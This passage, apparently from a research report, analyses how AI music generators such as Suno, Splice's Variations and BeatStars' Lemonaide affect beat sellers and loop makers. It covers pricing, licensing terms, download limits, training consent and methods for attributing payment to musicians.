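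More expensive deals include things that are harder for AI to replace. A producer can shorten the introduction, take the bass out under a verse or move the whole beat to a key that suits the singer. Generators still have trouble with changes that affect a whole track. A known producer's name in the credits may also bring listeners and attract a label's interest.

BandLab's help page addresses artists who don't want anyone else to be able to buy their beat. A generator may not give them that exclusivity, even though it makes a new beat for each user. Copyright law hasn't settled whether anyone owns a generated beat, and if nobody does, the artist may have no way to stop someone else from copying it.

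Beginners who sell cheap leases and offer no other service are therefore the most likely to lose income. Along with a few $30 sales, they would lose the small chance at a hit that comes with each lease. YoungKio's deal for "Old Town Road" began as one of these leases. Established producers who make custom beats for regular clients face much less risk.

Sellers can use generators too. If income grows with catalogue size, a producer who finishes ten beats a week instead of two has an advantage. The advantage shrinks as other producers do the same, since the number of buyers doesn't grow just because there are more beats.

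BeatStars itself has some protection because most of its revenue comes from the subscriptions creators pay for its business tools, and it takes only a small fee on sales. Batshon argues that this ties the company's success to its creators' success, which is true in the long run because sellers who earn nothing eventually leave. Until then, BeatStars still collects subscription fees from a beginner who uploads a hundred generated beats and sells none of them.

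### Lemonaide: generated melodies from paid producers

BeatStars has adopted generative AI meant to help its sellers. In 2023 it partnered with Lemonaide, a start-up founded by the hip-hop artist Michael "MJ" Jacob and the AI researcher Anirudh Mani. The companies' first joint product, Seeds, came out that August.

Seeds generates a melody, chords or both, in a key and mood that the user chooses. Its output is MIDI, which lists notes and their timings but contains no sound. The user loads the notes into music software, picks the instruments to play them and can move any note. This avoids one of the main problems with MusicGen, which outputs a finished mix. But Seeds leaves much more work to the producer, who gets only four or eight bars and still has to add drums and bass, arrange the beat and mix it.

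BeatStars includes 50 AI generations a month in its Starter plan and 250 in its Professional plan. For another $4.99 or $9.99 a month, depending on the plan, members can subscribe to a Collab Club model, which Lemonaide trained on the work of one well-known producer. Lex Luger and DJ Pain 1 are among the producers who have taken part. Subscribers to a Lex Luger model pay extra for his style, even though he didn't write the melodies it generates. A producer's reputation may therefore keep some of its value when a model does the composing, though the prices don't show how many people subscribe.

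BeatStars lets users release music made with Seeds royalty-free and without limits, but Collab Club output is royalty-free only until the song reaches a million streams or gets a major placement. The producer may also add other terms. The Collab Club licence is close to an ordinary lease, in which the artist pays a low price at first and negotiates again if the song succeeds.

Lemonaide trains only on music from producers who agree to take part and are paid. Fairly Trained, which certifies generative AI companies, has certified it, according to 6 'P's in AI Pods' *Fairly Trained*. BeatStars promises users that they can release the output with "zero concerns" about copyright. Consent makes a dispute less likely, but it can't guarantee that every contributor wrote every melody from scratch. The risk is probably small, since MIDI contains no recordings and copyright gives short phrases little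 protection.

Chowdhry (2026) reports in *BeatStars Acquires Lemonaide AI To Build Ethical Creator-Owned AI Music Ecosystem* that BeatStars bought Lemonaide in January 2026. Sean Gorman, the chief operating officer, said producers who train the models would keep an ownership share in what the models generate. Chowdhry also reports that the company's rights division will register and track the generated parts of songs and collect money for them.

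Berger treats this as a concrete case of ethical AI, with payment built into a working rights system. The existing payout system is an advantage, but the announcement gave no percentages, and it is hard to tell whose music shaped a given melody when many producers trained the same model. The plan is also hard to reconcile with the unlimited royalty-free licence that BeatStars described for Seeds before the acquisition. A lasting share would benefit the producers who trained the model, but artists would save less by using the tool, and the most price-conscious might switch to a generator with no such share.

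### Opt-outs and AI-generated beats

BeatStars has also tried to keep other companies from training on its catalogue. In April 2025 it made a deal with Sureel, a company that detects and traces the use of music in AI. According to Music Business Worldwide's *BeatStars teams up with Sureel to block AI companies from training*, Sureel registers the whole catalogue in a database of music that is off limits. AI developers can check their training data against the database, and approved developers get a portal for this. BeatStars and its creators get a dashboard meant to show which models people have tried to train on their work.

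BeatStars sends a formal opt-out notice for every track, but the notice doesn't block AI companies from using the music, because US law doesn't require them to honour it, as Radio X reported. The notice could still matter to a company that wants to avoid a lawsuit, and it makes it harder for anyone to claim ignorance later. A company that never checks the database can ignore the notice, and it is unclear how reliably the dashboard would detect such a company. Type beats are particularly exposed because producers post them publicly on YouTube to attract buyers.

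Even if every AI developer complied with the opt-out, generated beats would still compete with producers' beats. MusicGen was trained mostly on licensed stock music, and a generator can learn to make a passable trap beat without training on any from BeatStars. The opt-out protects producers from having their recordings used without permission, but it doesn't preserve demand for their leases.

The Lemonaide and Sureel deals both concern training, and neither sets a rule for sellers who generate a beat elsewhere and list it on BeatStars. Traktrain openly encourages the practice. It says generated beats sell as well as traditional ones, and that Traktrain, BeatStars and Airbit increasingly attract producers who use AI as their main tool. It gives no sales figures and has an interest in more uploads. It also tells sellers to rework, mix and master what the generator produces, which means many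 of the beats it describes are AI-assisted rather than fully generated.

Beatport, an unrelated store for electronic music, has taken a more cautious approach. It tries to identify tracks made with generative AI and flags them for its curators, who can consider this when choosing what to feature.

Disclosure matters even more for a beat than for a finished track, because the buyer intends to build a new song on it. Traktrain's *How to sell AI-generated tracks* (2025) lists legal uncertainty first among the reasons people don't sell the music they generate. If they do sell it, the buyer takes on that uncertainty. Someone who pays $100 for exclusive rights to an unlabelled generated beat may be buying rights the seller doesn't have.

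## Splice: AI versions of human-made loops

Even a beat by a human producer often contains recordings that the producer didn't make. A guitar loop, a drum loop and a few single hits can come from a library, and the rapper who leases the beat may never find out. Splice, founded in 2013, is one such library. In 2015 it began selling royalty-free samples one at a time, according to Splice's *The future of Music Creation Is here*, so producers no longer had to buy a whole pack to get one sound. It now has more than three million samples. Since April 2026 it has also sold AI-generated versions of them, and it pays the person who made the original.

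### How a loop library works

Splice charges $12.99 a month for 100 credits, $19.99 for 200 and $39.99 for 500. Every sample costs one credit, whether it is four bars of guitar or a single snare hit, so a subscriber who uses all the credits pays between 8 and 13 cents a download. Unused credits roll over to the next month.

Splice's terms are much more generous than those of a beat lease. "Royalty-free" means that the subscriber owes nothing more, however successful the song becomes, and Splice says that neither it nor the sample's maker claims any ownership of the new work.

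The subscriber still doesn't own the loop. Under Splice's licensing rules, someone who sells a recording that contains a loop only sublicenses the loop to the buyer. This weakens an exclusive licence for a beat built on Splice sounds, because thousands of other people can still download the same loop.

Shared loops can set off the same false copyright flags as shared beats. According to Splice, vocals and long instrumental loops cause the most trouble. The company issues certified licences to help affected users.

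### The loops in "Espresso"

Sabrina Carpenter's 2024 hit "Espresso" is the best-known example of a song built on Splice loops. MusicRadar's *Everyone can make this tune* describes how a producer called Pastel recreated its backing on TikTok with three files from one sample pack by the producer Oliver. The files were a guitar groove at 104 beats per minute, a disco drum loop that Pastel slowed from 105 to match, and a tom fill. The bass line wasn't a loop, so Pastel played it on a keyboard. The song also has several synthesiser parts and Carpenter's vocal.

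Music Week's *Hitmakers* lists Carpenter, Julian Bunetta, Amy Allen and Steph Jones as the writers, but not Oliver. It lists Bunetta as producer and gives UK sales of more than 1.5 million. At Splice's current prices, the three loops would cost 24 to 39 cents in credits, and Oliver would receive part of that.

Using the earlier round numbers, Oliver would have earned about $1,250 per million Spotify streams if he had leased out the same guitar and drums as a beat and kept half of the composition. That comparison overstates the benefit of leasing, because Carpenter's team might well have refused to give up half of the composition for a riff and a drum part. But a loop maker gives up any share of a hit in advance, in exchange for many small sales. Oliver doesn't always know where the loops end up. He says in Splice's *Oliver talks production tips, the “Espresso” sample, ’00s hip hop, and more*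 that he only recently noticed one in Blackpink's "Pink Venom".

When "Espresso" came out, producers had been able to buy single loops on Splice for nine years. Cheap loops had not made producers unnecessary, and "Espresso" still needed a bass line, a melody, words and a singer. An AI generator can save a producer only about 13 cents per loop, so to attract loop buyers it would have to offer a better fit with their song or a sound that other producers don't have. Splice's AI tools are meant to offer both.

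### What Variations, Craft and Magic Fit change

Splice announced three tools on 15 April 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Splice launches AI tools that compensate sample creators* (2026). The main one, Variations, generates new versions of a loop. Ordinary software can already slow a drum loop by one beat per minute, as Pastel did, or shift a guitar part to another key. Making a riff written over one chord follow a four-chord progression is much harder. Variations can change a loop's structure, as well as its key and tempo, while keeping its general character.

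The producer works in a digital audio workstation (DAW), the program used to record, arrange and mix music. After downloading a loop, the producer clicks a button and gets five variations, which by default match the project's key and tempo. According to Splice's instructions, the producer can give certain notes more weight and set how closely the variations stick to them. The version for the DAW Ableton Live also has controls for how complex the harmony and rhythm are.

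Craft turns a sample into an instrument, so a producer can, for example, play one sung syllable across a keyboard as a melody. Magic Fit is meant to adapt any Splice sound to the chords and rhythm of the producer's session. Splice scheduled it for summer 2026 and gave few details at the launch.

In 2024 Splice's chief executive, Kakul Srivastava, ruled out using AI to "generate" a library of samples, according to MusicRadar's *Splice launches generative AI tools that fairly compensate sample creators*. Splice has kept to this in a literal sense, since every variation starts from a human-made loop. But the file the producer drags into the song is still a generated sample, and it may replace a second human-made loop.

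Variations may also reduce the recognition loop makers get. Splice advertises them as a way to move beyond popular, recognisable sounds. Pastel could identify Oliver's guitar part because it was nearly unchanged. If Bunetta had used a variation, Splice would still have known which loop it came from, but fans might never have found out.

### What the maker earns

The maker gets one payment when a producer downloads the loop as a source and another when the producer downloads a variation. Each download costs the producer one credit. Listening to the five variations is free, so a producer who rejects them all pays only for the source.

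Music Business Worldwide reports that Splice pays a loop's maker each time someone uses the loop as a source. Splice's instructions suggest a narrower policy, since they tell producers to download the loop if they haven't already licensed it and mention no further charge if they have. If a producer downloaded a loop last year and takes one variation today, the maker apparently gets one new payment, not two.

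Splice promises payment in its guides to Variations but gives no amount, so the following example is only an illustration. It assumes a maker gets 5 cents per credit and uses invented download numbers.

| | Original loops downloaded | Variations downloaded | Maker's monthly income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Variations | 1,000 | 0 | $50.00 |
| Variations add to downloads | 1,000 | 200 | $60.00 |
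| Variations replace the maker's other loops | 800 | 200 | $50.00 |
| Producers mostly vary other makers' loops | 800 | 50 | $42.50 |

Which of these happens depends on whether subscribers have credits to spare. Someone who usually finishes the month with 30 unused credits can spend them on variations and still download as many loops as before, but someone who always runs out has to give up a loop for each variation. If every subscriber always ran out, and Splice gained no subscribers or upgrades, makers as a group would earn the same total as before, with more of it going to those whose loops people like to adapt.

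Some subscribers don't spend credits on variations. Splice's *How to use Variations in Ableton 12.4+* lists three plans on which variations are unmetered in Ableton Live, including the two more expensive general plans. The guide doesn't explain how Splice calculates the maker's payment when a subscriber spends no credits.

One possible method comes from stock photography. Adobe's *Contributor FAQ Creative Cloud for Teams and Enterprise Pro Edition* (2026) describes a plan with unlimited downloads in which contributors share 33 per cent of revenue in proportion to their downloads. Suppose Splice did the same with a subscriber who pays $12.99 a month, the price of its unmetered plan for another DAW. Makers would share $4.29, or about 11 cents per loop if the subscriber downloaded 40 loops. If the subscriber also downloaded 40 variations, each download would earn about 5 cents, and the maker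 of a loop with no variations would earn half as much as before. Splice may well use a different formula, but "paid for every variation" can mean extra money on one plan and a different division of the same money on another.

### Did the makers agree?

Planet Money reports that musicians' advocates have asked AI companies for informed consent, fair compensation and transparency. Splice has said much more about compensation than about consent. Wieduwilt (2026), who writes about AI tools for musicians, notes that Splice's press materials don't address whether makers opted in to having their samples used this way. Splice's FAQ for the plugin covers payment and training data but mentions no way for makers to opt in or out.

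Splice says it trained Variations on "licensed, royalty-free content", and its *Responsible AI Principles* (2025) limits training to sounds the company has the rights to use. This suggests that Splice has legal permission, but that permission can come from a broad contract a loop maker signed years before Variations existed. Splice also promises on its subscription page that it will "never train AI on your work". The page is written for subscribers, and the plugin FAQ rules out training on their projects, so the promise may not cover the people who make the loops.

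Some makers approve of the tools. More than 50 producers and sample makers spent a year testing early versions, according to Splice's *From inspiration to expression*. Oliver endorsed the tools at the launch, as did Ms Mavy, the founder of the sample label Afroplug, who said they would give makers more ways to earn. But Splice chose whom to quote, and a few endorsements don't establish that everyone whose work is in the catalogue of three million sounds agreed. Consent is clearer in Lemonaide's approach on BeatStars, which trains a model only on the work of producers who sign up.

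### Attribution with and without a known source

Splice can easily work out whose loop a variation came from without analysing the audio, because the producer chooses the loop before generating anything. The software only has to record that choice.

However, the record covers only the source loop. The model behind Variations learned from many other recordings, and the payments Splice describes go to the source loop's maker, with nothing extra for the people whose recordings trained the model.

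A song generator usually has no source loop. The user types a prompt, and the model draws on everything it learned in training. According to Planet Money, Suno has acknowledged in court filings that its training data included practically every music file of reasonable quality on the open internet. To pay musicians according to their influence on a particular song, someone has to estimate that influence. Companies that offer attribution for AI music include Musical AI and Sureel, which handles BeatStars' opt-outs.

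Systems of this type can start by measuring similarity. An audio network turns the generated song and each training recording into lists of numbers, and the system finds the recordings with the closest lists. If the three closest have similarity scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, the payment could be split between them in proportion, at 45, 30 and 25 per cent. This takes fairly little computation and doesn't require access to the generator. But two disco drum parts can sound alike because disco drummers tend to put the kick on every beat, and a generated song can resemble a recording that the model never trained on.

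Another approach tries to measure what the recording did to the model:

influence = chance of this output with the recording in training − chance without it

Measuring exactly how much each recording influenced an output requires retraining the model separately without each one. This is infeasible with millions of songs, so researchers use approximations. They can calculate how strongly each recording pushed the model's weights towards the output, or adjust the finished model to "unlearn" a recording and measure how much less likely the output becomes. Both methods require access to the model and knowledge of what was in the training data.

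Even exact measurements of influence can give odd results. Suppose the training data contains two almost identical funk guitar loops. The model has a 10 per cent chance of producing a certain riff if it trains on either or both loops, and a 2 per cent chance if it trains on neither. Removing one loop does not change the chance, because the model can still learn from the other. Each loop therefore has a measured influence of zero, though together they raise the chance by eight percentage points.

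The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain, deals with this by adding the recordings in every possible order and averaging what each contributes. Whichever funk loop comes first adds eight points and the other adds none, so each averages four. But even 20 recordings can form more than a million different training sets, so a real system would have to estimate the average from a small sample.

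Near-duplicates are common in beat-making, and thousands of trap drum loops use much the same pattern. Attribution is therefore likely to be least reliable for generic beats, which are also the easiest for a generator to replace.

Attribution methods are hard to check because nobody can tell by listening which recordings influenced a model. A good test is to remove the recordings that the method ranks highest, retrain the model, and see whether the output becomes much less likely than it does after removing recordings at random. Researchers can do this with a small model, but each check on a generator of Suno's size would require another full training run. A method that works on the small model may also fail on the large one.

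In September 2026, the law firm Venable (2026) still considered it an open question whether attribution could become reliable enough for people to trust and trade on. It cited a projection by CISAC, the confederation of authors' societies, and the consultancy PMP Strategy that generative AI could put 24 per cent of music creators' revenues at risk by 2028 without adequate safeguards. Venable rightly warned against treating this as a definitive forecast. Better attribution wouldn't remove that risk by itself, because it can be used to divide a payment among musicians but not to determine how large the payment should be.

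### Help with a beat, or the whole beat

In surveys, "AI assistance" can mean almost anything. Uppbeat, a platform that supplies music and other material to online creators, surveyed 1,792 creative professionals in February and March 2026 and interviewed 13 in depth. *Where Artists Draw the Line On AI* (Houghton, 2026) reports that only 6.7 per cent, or about 120 people, found fully AI-generated content acceptable, while almost 60 per cent were happy to use AI assistance in their work. People aged 16 to 24 were the least likely to use AI tools.

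These figures suggest that many creators distinguish between AI that helps them and AI that replaces them, but they are weak evidence about beats. The respondents included YouTubers and other creators as well as musicians, and Uppbeat has a commercial interest in what creators will accept. Houghton lists email drafts, metadata and scheduling promotion among the tasks for which musicians used AI, so someone who uses a chatbot to write to venues but makes every drum part by hand could count towards the 60 per cent.

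Different musical uses of AI affect different people's work. Stem separation splits an existing recording into parts, which makes old records easier to sample. Automatic mastering adjusts the loudness and tone of a finished mix, so it competes with mastering engineers. A tool that suggests a melody or a drum pattern may replace a loop or a co-writer, but the producer still has to build the beat. Only a generator that produces the whole instrumental competes directly with a beat maker's finished product.

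Software companies increasingly sell these functions together. Sound On Sound reports that the DAW Fender Studio Pro 8.1 improves stem separation and adds a tool that creates backing parts to fit the user's music, both through the same partnership. A producer who buys it to isolate a vocal also gets a substitute for some session players and loops.

In November 2026, Splice released a test version of its own DAW, Splice Create, which Synthtopia covered in *Splice Create Combines A Full DAW With Integrated Sound Library* (2026). The program includes stem separation, Variations and an assistant that takes spoken or typed commands. It can also generate drum patterns, melodies, bass lines and chords as MIDI notes. The producer still chooses the sounds and arranges the parts, and Synthtopia describes the program as a way to develop those skills rather than to generate finished tracks.

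Splice also sells human-made MIDI patterns for up to three credits each. If a producer instead generates a drum pattern and plays it with downloaded drum hits, the people who recorded the hits get paid. But a pattern generated from scratch has no source loop, so there is no original maker for Splice to pay through the system it built for Variations.

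## Suno: selling generated music by subscription

Splice's tools leave a producer to finish the beat, while Suno generates whole songs. Subscribers type a description or paste in lyrics, and Suno returns two complete versions of a song. They can turn off the vocals to get a beat. Four people who had worked together at a financial technology company founded Suno in 2022. They first planned to build software for exploring music libraries, as Tianshi (2026) recounts in *Suno*, a profile for investors.

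### Two million subscribers

In February 2026 Suno's chief executive, Mikey Shulman, announced 2 million paying subscribers and $300 million in annual recurring revenue, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno*. Annual recurring revenue is what current subscriptions would bring in over a year if nobody joined or left, so for a growing company it is higher than the money received. The Next Web's *Suno raises at a $5.4bn valuation* puts Suno's 2025 revenue at roughly $150 million.

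Suno's revenue has grown very fast. Sacra's *Suno* estimates recurring revenue of $45 million at the end of 2024, and The Wall Street Journal reported $200 million in November 2025. In June 2026 Suno raised more than $400 million at a valuation of $5.4 billion, according to Reuters' *AI music startup Suno raises funding at $5.4 billion valuation* (2026). That valuation is 18 times the February revenue figure. The February totals were still the latest when Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* came out in September, so they don't reflect how subscribers reacted to the download limits Suno introduced that month.

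An income of $300 million a year from 2 million subscribers is $150 each, or $12.50 a month. The Pro plan costs $10 a month, or $8 with annual billing, and Premier costs $30, or $24 with annual billing. If subscribers bought nothing else, between an eighth and just over a quarter of them would be on Premier and the rest on Pro.

Suno's newer subscribers seem to be paying less than its earlier ones. Tianshi gives a total of 1 million subscribers in November 2025, when recurring revenue was $200 million. The second million therefore added only about $100 each, close to the $96 price of a year of Pro. This is a rough estimate from round numbers, but it suggests that the growth isn't coming mainly from professional studios.

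Suno's $300 million in recurring revenue is just under 1 per cent of the $31.7 billion that recorded music earned in 2025. This slightly overstates Suno's share, because IFPI counts wholesale income and Suno's figure is what customers pay. Suno's revenue is also nearly four times the roughly $79 million a year that the beat marketplace BeatStars was paying creators, by its latest figures.

### Whose money is it?

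If most of Suno's customers had never paid for music production before, most of its revenue is new spending. Tianshi divides the customers into casual users, video and podcast makers, and professional musicians. Casual users are the largest group, and most of them have no formal musical training. Professional musicians are the smallest group but bring in the most revenue per person.

Suno's recent products also suit hobbyists. In October 2026 it launched Speech, which makes spoken audio such as poems and meditations. In November it added Visuals, which makes video clips of up to 15 seconds and uses separately sold credits. Brody (2026), in *Introducing Visuals*, calls all this "creative entertainment" and gives the example of someone turning a voice memo into a wedding song. Brody, Suno's chief product officer, is describing the customers Suno wants. Still, if Suno expected to grow by replacing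 beat makers, it probably would not have made speech and video its next priority.

Evidence on professionals' use of generative tools is mixed. Harvey Mason Jr., who runs the Recording Academy, said in December 2025 that "every" songwriter and producer he knew had used Suno. But in a November 2025 survey, only 6 per cent of producers reported using fully generative tools, and 82 per cent opposed generating whole songs from text. Both could be true, since producers may try a tool once without adopting it for their work, and Mason's acquaintances are hardly typical. Some producers may also be reluctant to admit using such tools. Tianshi cites both Mason and the survey but doesn't say how the surveyed producers were selected.

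The singer-songwriter Ali Gatie told Axios that he uses Suno to turn rough ideas into demos, then finishes the songs with his producers. That could save the cost of a demo session or a few leased beats, but the producers still have work. If many artists worked this way, the people who make demos would lose work.

None of this shows what Suno's subscribers used to buy, but even a small share of them could matter a great deal to beat sellers. Suppose one subscriber in twenty would otherwise have leased four $30 beats a year. Those 100,000 people would have spent $12 million a year, which is about 15 per cent of BeatStars' recent annual payouts but only 4 per cent of Suno's revenue. Suno could therefore seriously damage the market for cheap leases even if it is mostly a hobby product. BeatStars' payouts were still rising in January 2026, which is evidence against a large loss by then, but half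 of Suno's subscribers had joined only in the previous few months.

Suno may also take listening time from recordings even if no one uploads a song. C.C. Gong, an investor at Menlo Ventures, wrote that Suno now accounts for most of her listening. Her firm led Suno's $250 million funding round, so she is not a typical or neutral listener.

### v6 and the licensing deals

On 9 September 2026 Suno replaced its older models with the v6 family, the first it had developed with record companies. Paying subscribers get the main v6 model and a less predictable version called v6-wild, and free users get the faster v6-mini.

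Brody told Music Business Worldwide that Suno had trained v6 from scratch on different data (*Suno launches v6 AI music models*, 2026). The company used music licensed from its partners and data about users' preferences. It used no data from Universal or Sony, which are still suing Suno over the earlier models.

The preference data come from the two versions Suno makes for each request. Suno records signs of which one the user likes better and tunes its models to produce more music like it. If people kept choosing the version with the shorter introduction, for instance, the model could learn to get to the verse sooner. Suno says these data don't include audio that people upload, although its terms would allow it to train on that too.

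Brody argues that design and tuning do more for quality than the choice of training recordings. If so, even the largest labels have limited bargaining power, because generators don't need their catalogues. Shulman calls v6 Suno's best model yet, but *Introducing v6* (Shulman, 2026) reports no listening test against the previous model. Users can't run their own comparison either, because the old models are no longer available.

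v6 also owes something to its predecessors. Axios reports that Suno applied technical lessons and knowledge of users' preferences from the earlier models. Those models produced the songs that taught Suno what people like, and Suno had trained them on recordings that it had no licence for. Retraining on licensed music removes the recordings but not the commercial head start.

Warner, the first large partner, settled its lawsuit in November 2025. Brody says Warner chooses which music to hand over for training. BMG signed in August 2026. Believe, a distribution company that owns the self-release service TuneCore, announced its deal the day before v6 came out. Music Week's *Suno rolls out new generation of AI music models* (2026) quotes a statement that artists who consent will receive compensation.

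Believe had blocked the distribution of Suno songs in April. The new deal gives Suno music to train on and lets artists distribute songs made with the licensed models through Believe and TuneCore. For anyone hoping to release a track, being able to distribute it may matter more than any improvement in the sound.

Suno now shares part of its revenue with its partners, who decide how to distribute the money, but it hasn't disclosed the terms. According to Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters set to grow*, Robert Kyncl told staff that Warner's artists and songwriters will for the first time earn money from people making music as well as from people listening to it.

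For every 10 per cent of its revenue that Suno shared, its partners would divide $30 million a year, based on February's figures. If human recordings lost 1 per cent of recorded-music revenue to generated music, the loss would be $317 million, more than Suno's entire recurring revenue. Revenue sharing could become valuable to Warner's artists, but at its present size it can't compensate the whole industry for lost listening.

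### Stems, editing and Suno Studio

Shulman says users can ask v6, for example, to take a riff from 45 seconds into a recording, isolate the guitar and build a beat around it. They can also give the chorus to a gospel choir while preserving everything else, or change a single word of the lyrics. If these edits work reliably, v6 removes much of the practical problem with MusicGen, whose users had to accept a finished mix or start again.

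Suno uses recognition services, including Audible Magic and ACRCloud, to block uploads of copyrighted audio, so a producer probably can't build a beat by uploading somebody else's hit. The filter would block the Nine Inch Nails recording that YoungKio sampled, for example, if it recognised it.

Suno Studio is the company's browser-based DAW. Premier subscribers can import a Suno song as stems, arrange them on a timeline, record their own audio and generate a new part to go with the rest. They can export the full song, a selected section or the separate stems. In November 2026 the company also announced Bridge, which connects Suno to the DAW a producer already uses.

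Pro subscribers also get stems. In April 2026, Suno advertised splitting songs into up to 12 vocal and instrument parts. The word "splitting" suggests that the software separates a finished mix, which can leave traces of one instrument in another. Parts that Studio generates individually should be cleaner. Either may be good enough for a rapper who wants to turn down the snare, but a mixing engineer may have higher standards.

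### What a track costs

Suno has limited song downloads since 3 September 2026. Suno's *An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service* (2026) sets the limit at 20 a month for Pro subscribers and 60 for Premier subscribers. It gave free users seven downloads in total, for personal use only. By October, free accounts opened after the change got only occasional trial downloads, according to *Suno Download Limits*, a guide by Mubert, a competing music generator.

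According to Suno's *Upcoming Changes FAQ*, a song counts as one download in every format, including all its stems. Unused downloads don't carry over to the next month. The limits also apply to older songs, so a Pro subscriber with 400 songs would need 20 months to download them all or have to pay for extra downloads. In October, Mubert could find no published price for these.

By late November Suno had added a Platinum plan, which Terms.Law's *Suno AI Music Rights* lists at $120 a month. At five credits a song, the plans work out as follows:

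| Plan | Monthly price | Songs generated, at most | Price per generated song | Downloads | Price per download |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $8–10 | 500 | 1.6–2 cents | 20 | 40–50 cents |
| Premier | $24–30 | 2,000 | 1.2–1.5 cents | 60 | 40–50 cents |
| Platinum | $120 | 3,000 | 4 cents | 120 | $1 |

Platinum looks like a bad deal for downloads alone, but it also includes 20,000 credits for Visuals.

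A downloaded track at 40 to 50 cents costs at most a sixtieth as much as a $30 lease. Few artists will pay so little, because few finish 20 songs a month. A rapper who subscribes to Pro and releases one song a month pays $8 to $10 for each. One who subscribes all year and finishes four songs pays $24 to $30 for each, little or no less than a lease.

That rapper may still prefer Suno for other reasons. Pro allows 25 attempts for every download, and a beat store can't rewrite a chorus on request. Suno also says it takes no stake in what paying users earn from their songs, whereas a lease usually requires the artist to give up half of the composition. That half is worth a lot only if the song succeeds, so for most buyers the lease price and the time spent searching matter more.

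### What keeps the price above zero

Computing is the main cost of running a generator, and it is getting cheaper. According to Tianshi, Suno spent $32 million on computing and $2,000 on data from its founding to January 2024. If several companies offered much the same music without restrictions, competition would push the price towards the computing cost of one more song. At Suno's credit rates, a generated song already costs the user only a cent or two.

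Licence fees can stop the price from falling that far, but their effect depends on how the contract calculates them. Suppose a song costs 1 cent to generate, and competition leaves no profit. A company that owes labels 20 per cent of its revenue would have to charge 1.25 cents, of which the labels would get a quarter of a cent. A fixed fee of 20 cents per download would raise the price to 21 cents because, unlike a percentage, it doesn't shrink as the price falls.

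Download limits work more like the fixed fee. People can generate songs almost for free but can keep only a small number of usable files, and each file costs about 25 times as much as a generation on Pro. The limits came out of the Warner settlement, which called for paid accounts and monthly caps with the option to buy more. They give the labels some protection even if the revenue share is modest.

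Suno says it limits downloads to stop "bad actors" from exporting music in bulk. Someone who wanted 500 songs a month for streaming fraud used to need one $10 Pro subscription. With ordinary Pro downloads, they would now need 25 subscriptions, which cost $250. That could make the fraud unprofitable if each track earns only a few cents.

The exception for Suno Studio weakens this considerably. Premier subscribers can download their work from Studio without limit, because Suno wants to preserve professional workflows. They can also import a finished Suno song into Studio and export it again, and Suno gives no maximum number of songs in its announcement or FAQ. Unless Suno restricts this otherwise, a Premier subscriber could still download 2,000 songs this way for $30, or 1.5 cents each.

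Competitors may also undermine the download limits. Mubert charges for generation and doesn't ration downloads. An open model such as YuE2 runs on the user's own hardware, where no label can impose a monthly cap. Suno can charge more than these alternatives only as long as people think its songs, editing tools or access to distributors are worth the difference.

Even if the limits hold, they keep the price at about 50 cents. That may help protect the royalty pool from mass uploads, but it does little to protect someone selling leases for $30.

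### The terms, as a producer would read them

Suno assigns Pro and Premier subscribers "all of its right, title and interest" in any output it owns, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Suno Terms of Service*. The clause doesn't mention Platinum subscribers, so Terms.Law advises them not to assume they get the same assignment.

Suno passes on only the rights "owned by Suno", and it may own none, since the law generally doesn't protect music without enough human authorship. It gives no warranty that any copyright exists in the output. *They Didn’t Own the Music Used to Create the Platform*, by PCAM, a British body for composers who work in media, describes the arrangement as "pay-to-use" rather than "pay-to-own".

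Before the September changes, Suno's *What rights do I have with a paid subscription?* gave subscribers permission to use songs commercially if they made them while subscribed. Now subscribers also have to use one of their downloads on a song before releasing or selling it. The permission then lasts even if the subscription ends. Recording a song as it plays, or ripping the stream, breaches the terms and doesn't count as a download.

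The main exception is remixes of songs that other Suno users have opened for reworking. These are limited to personal, non-commercial use on every plan, even after a download, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno limits Pro subscribers to 20 song downloads per month*. A rapper who hears a good instrumental on Suno's public feed therefore can't remix it there and release the song. On BeatStars, one person makes a beat and another pays to build on it, so although Suno competes with beat makers, its remix feature doesn't replace the beat store.

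Users bear most of the legal risk. According to ConductAtlas, Suno gives no warranty that using its output won't infringe someone's rights. Suno also limits its total liability to the greater of $100 or what the user paid in the last six months. That comes to $100 for a Pro subscriber and $180 for someone paying monthly for Premier. Terms.Law found no promise in Suno's terms or price list to cover subscribers against copyright claims.

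If a beat maker sells exclusive rights to a Suno beat for $100 and the buyer's song attracts a copyright claim, the buyer may seek compensation from the beat maker, who can recover very little from Suno. A human producer's beat can also contain an uncleared sample, as YoungKio's did, but that producer knows where the sample came from and can help clear it. A Suno user usually has no way of knowing which recordings influenced a beat.

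The terms also state that "applicable rights holders" may be entitled to revenue when a user distributes output on other platforms. They don't name those rights holders or give a rate. This is only a possibility for now, but it matters to an artist who chose Suno to avoid splitting royalties.

Users also give Suno a permanent, irrevocable licence to use everything they submit, including to improve its models. A producer who uploads an original guitar part keeps the rights to it but can't later withdraw Suno's permission. Uploading a leased beat or a library loop is riskier, because the subscriber is probably granting permission that only the owner can give.

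### Udio, ElevenLabs and Google

Udio, Suno's closest rival, no longer offers most of what a beat buyer needs. It settled with Universal in October 2025 and switched off downloads. After users complained, it gave them 48 hours to retrieve their old songs. It now has licences from Universal, Warner, the publisher Kobalt and Merlin, which negotiates for independent labels. Tianshi describes a shift from making original songs to letting fans remix existing ones. Music made on Udio therefore has to stay there, and a rapper can't legally take a beat from it and release a song.

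ElevenLabs, which started in AI speech, launched Eleven Music in August 2025 and already had training agreements with Merlin and Kobalt. Tianshi reports that Eleven Music's output is cleared for commercial use, and that its enterprise plans cover all online and offline purposes. Those terms should appeal to an advertising agency more than Suno's do, though a beginner may care more about the sound and the monthly price.

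Google's Lyria 3 Pro, released in March 2026, makes tracks of up to three minutes from text or images. According to Tianshi, Google trains Lyria only on music that its terms of service give it the right to use. As with Splice, that right doesn't show that the musicians agreed to this use. Google's main advantage is distribution. It can put Lyria in YouTube and Gemini, and it offers the model to other developers, so music subscriptions don't have to cover all its costs.

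| Service | Music used for training | Taking tracks elsewhere | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suno v6 | Licensed from Warner, BMG, Believe and TuneCore artists | Monthly limits, none in Studio | With a paid download, except remixes |
| Udio's new platform | Authorised and licensed music | No | None outside the platform |
| Eleven Music | Licensed through Merlin and Kobalt | Yes | Yes, broadest on enterprise plans |
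| Lyria 3 | Music Google has a contractual right to use | Available to outside developers | Depends on the Google product |

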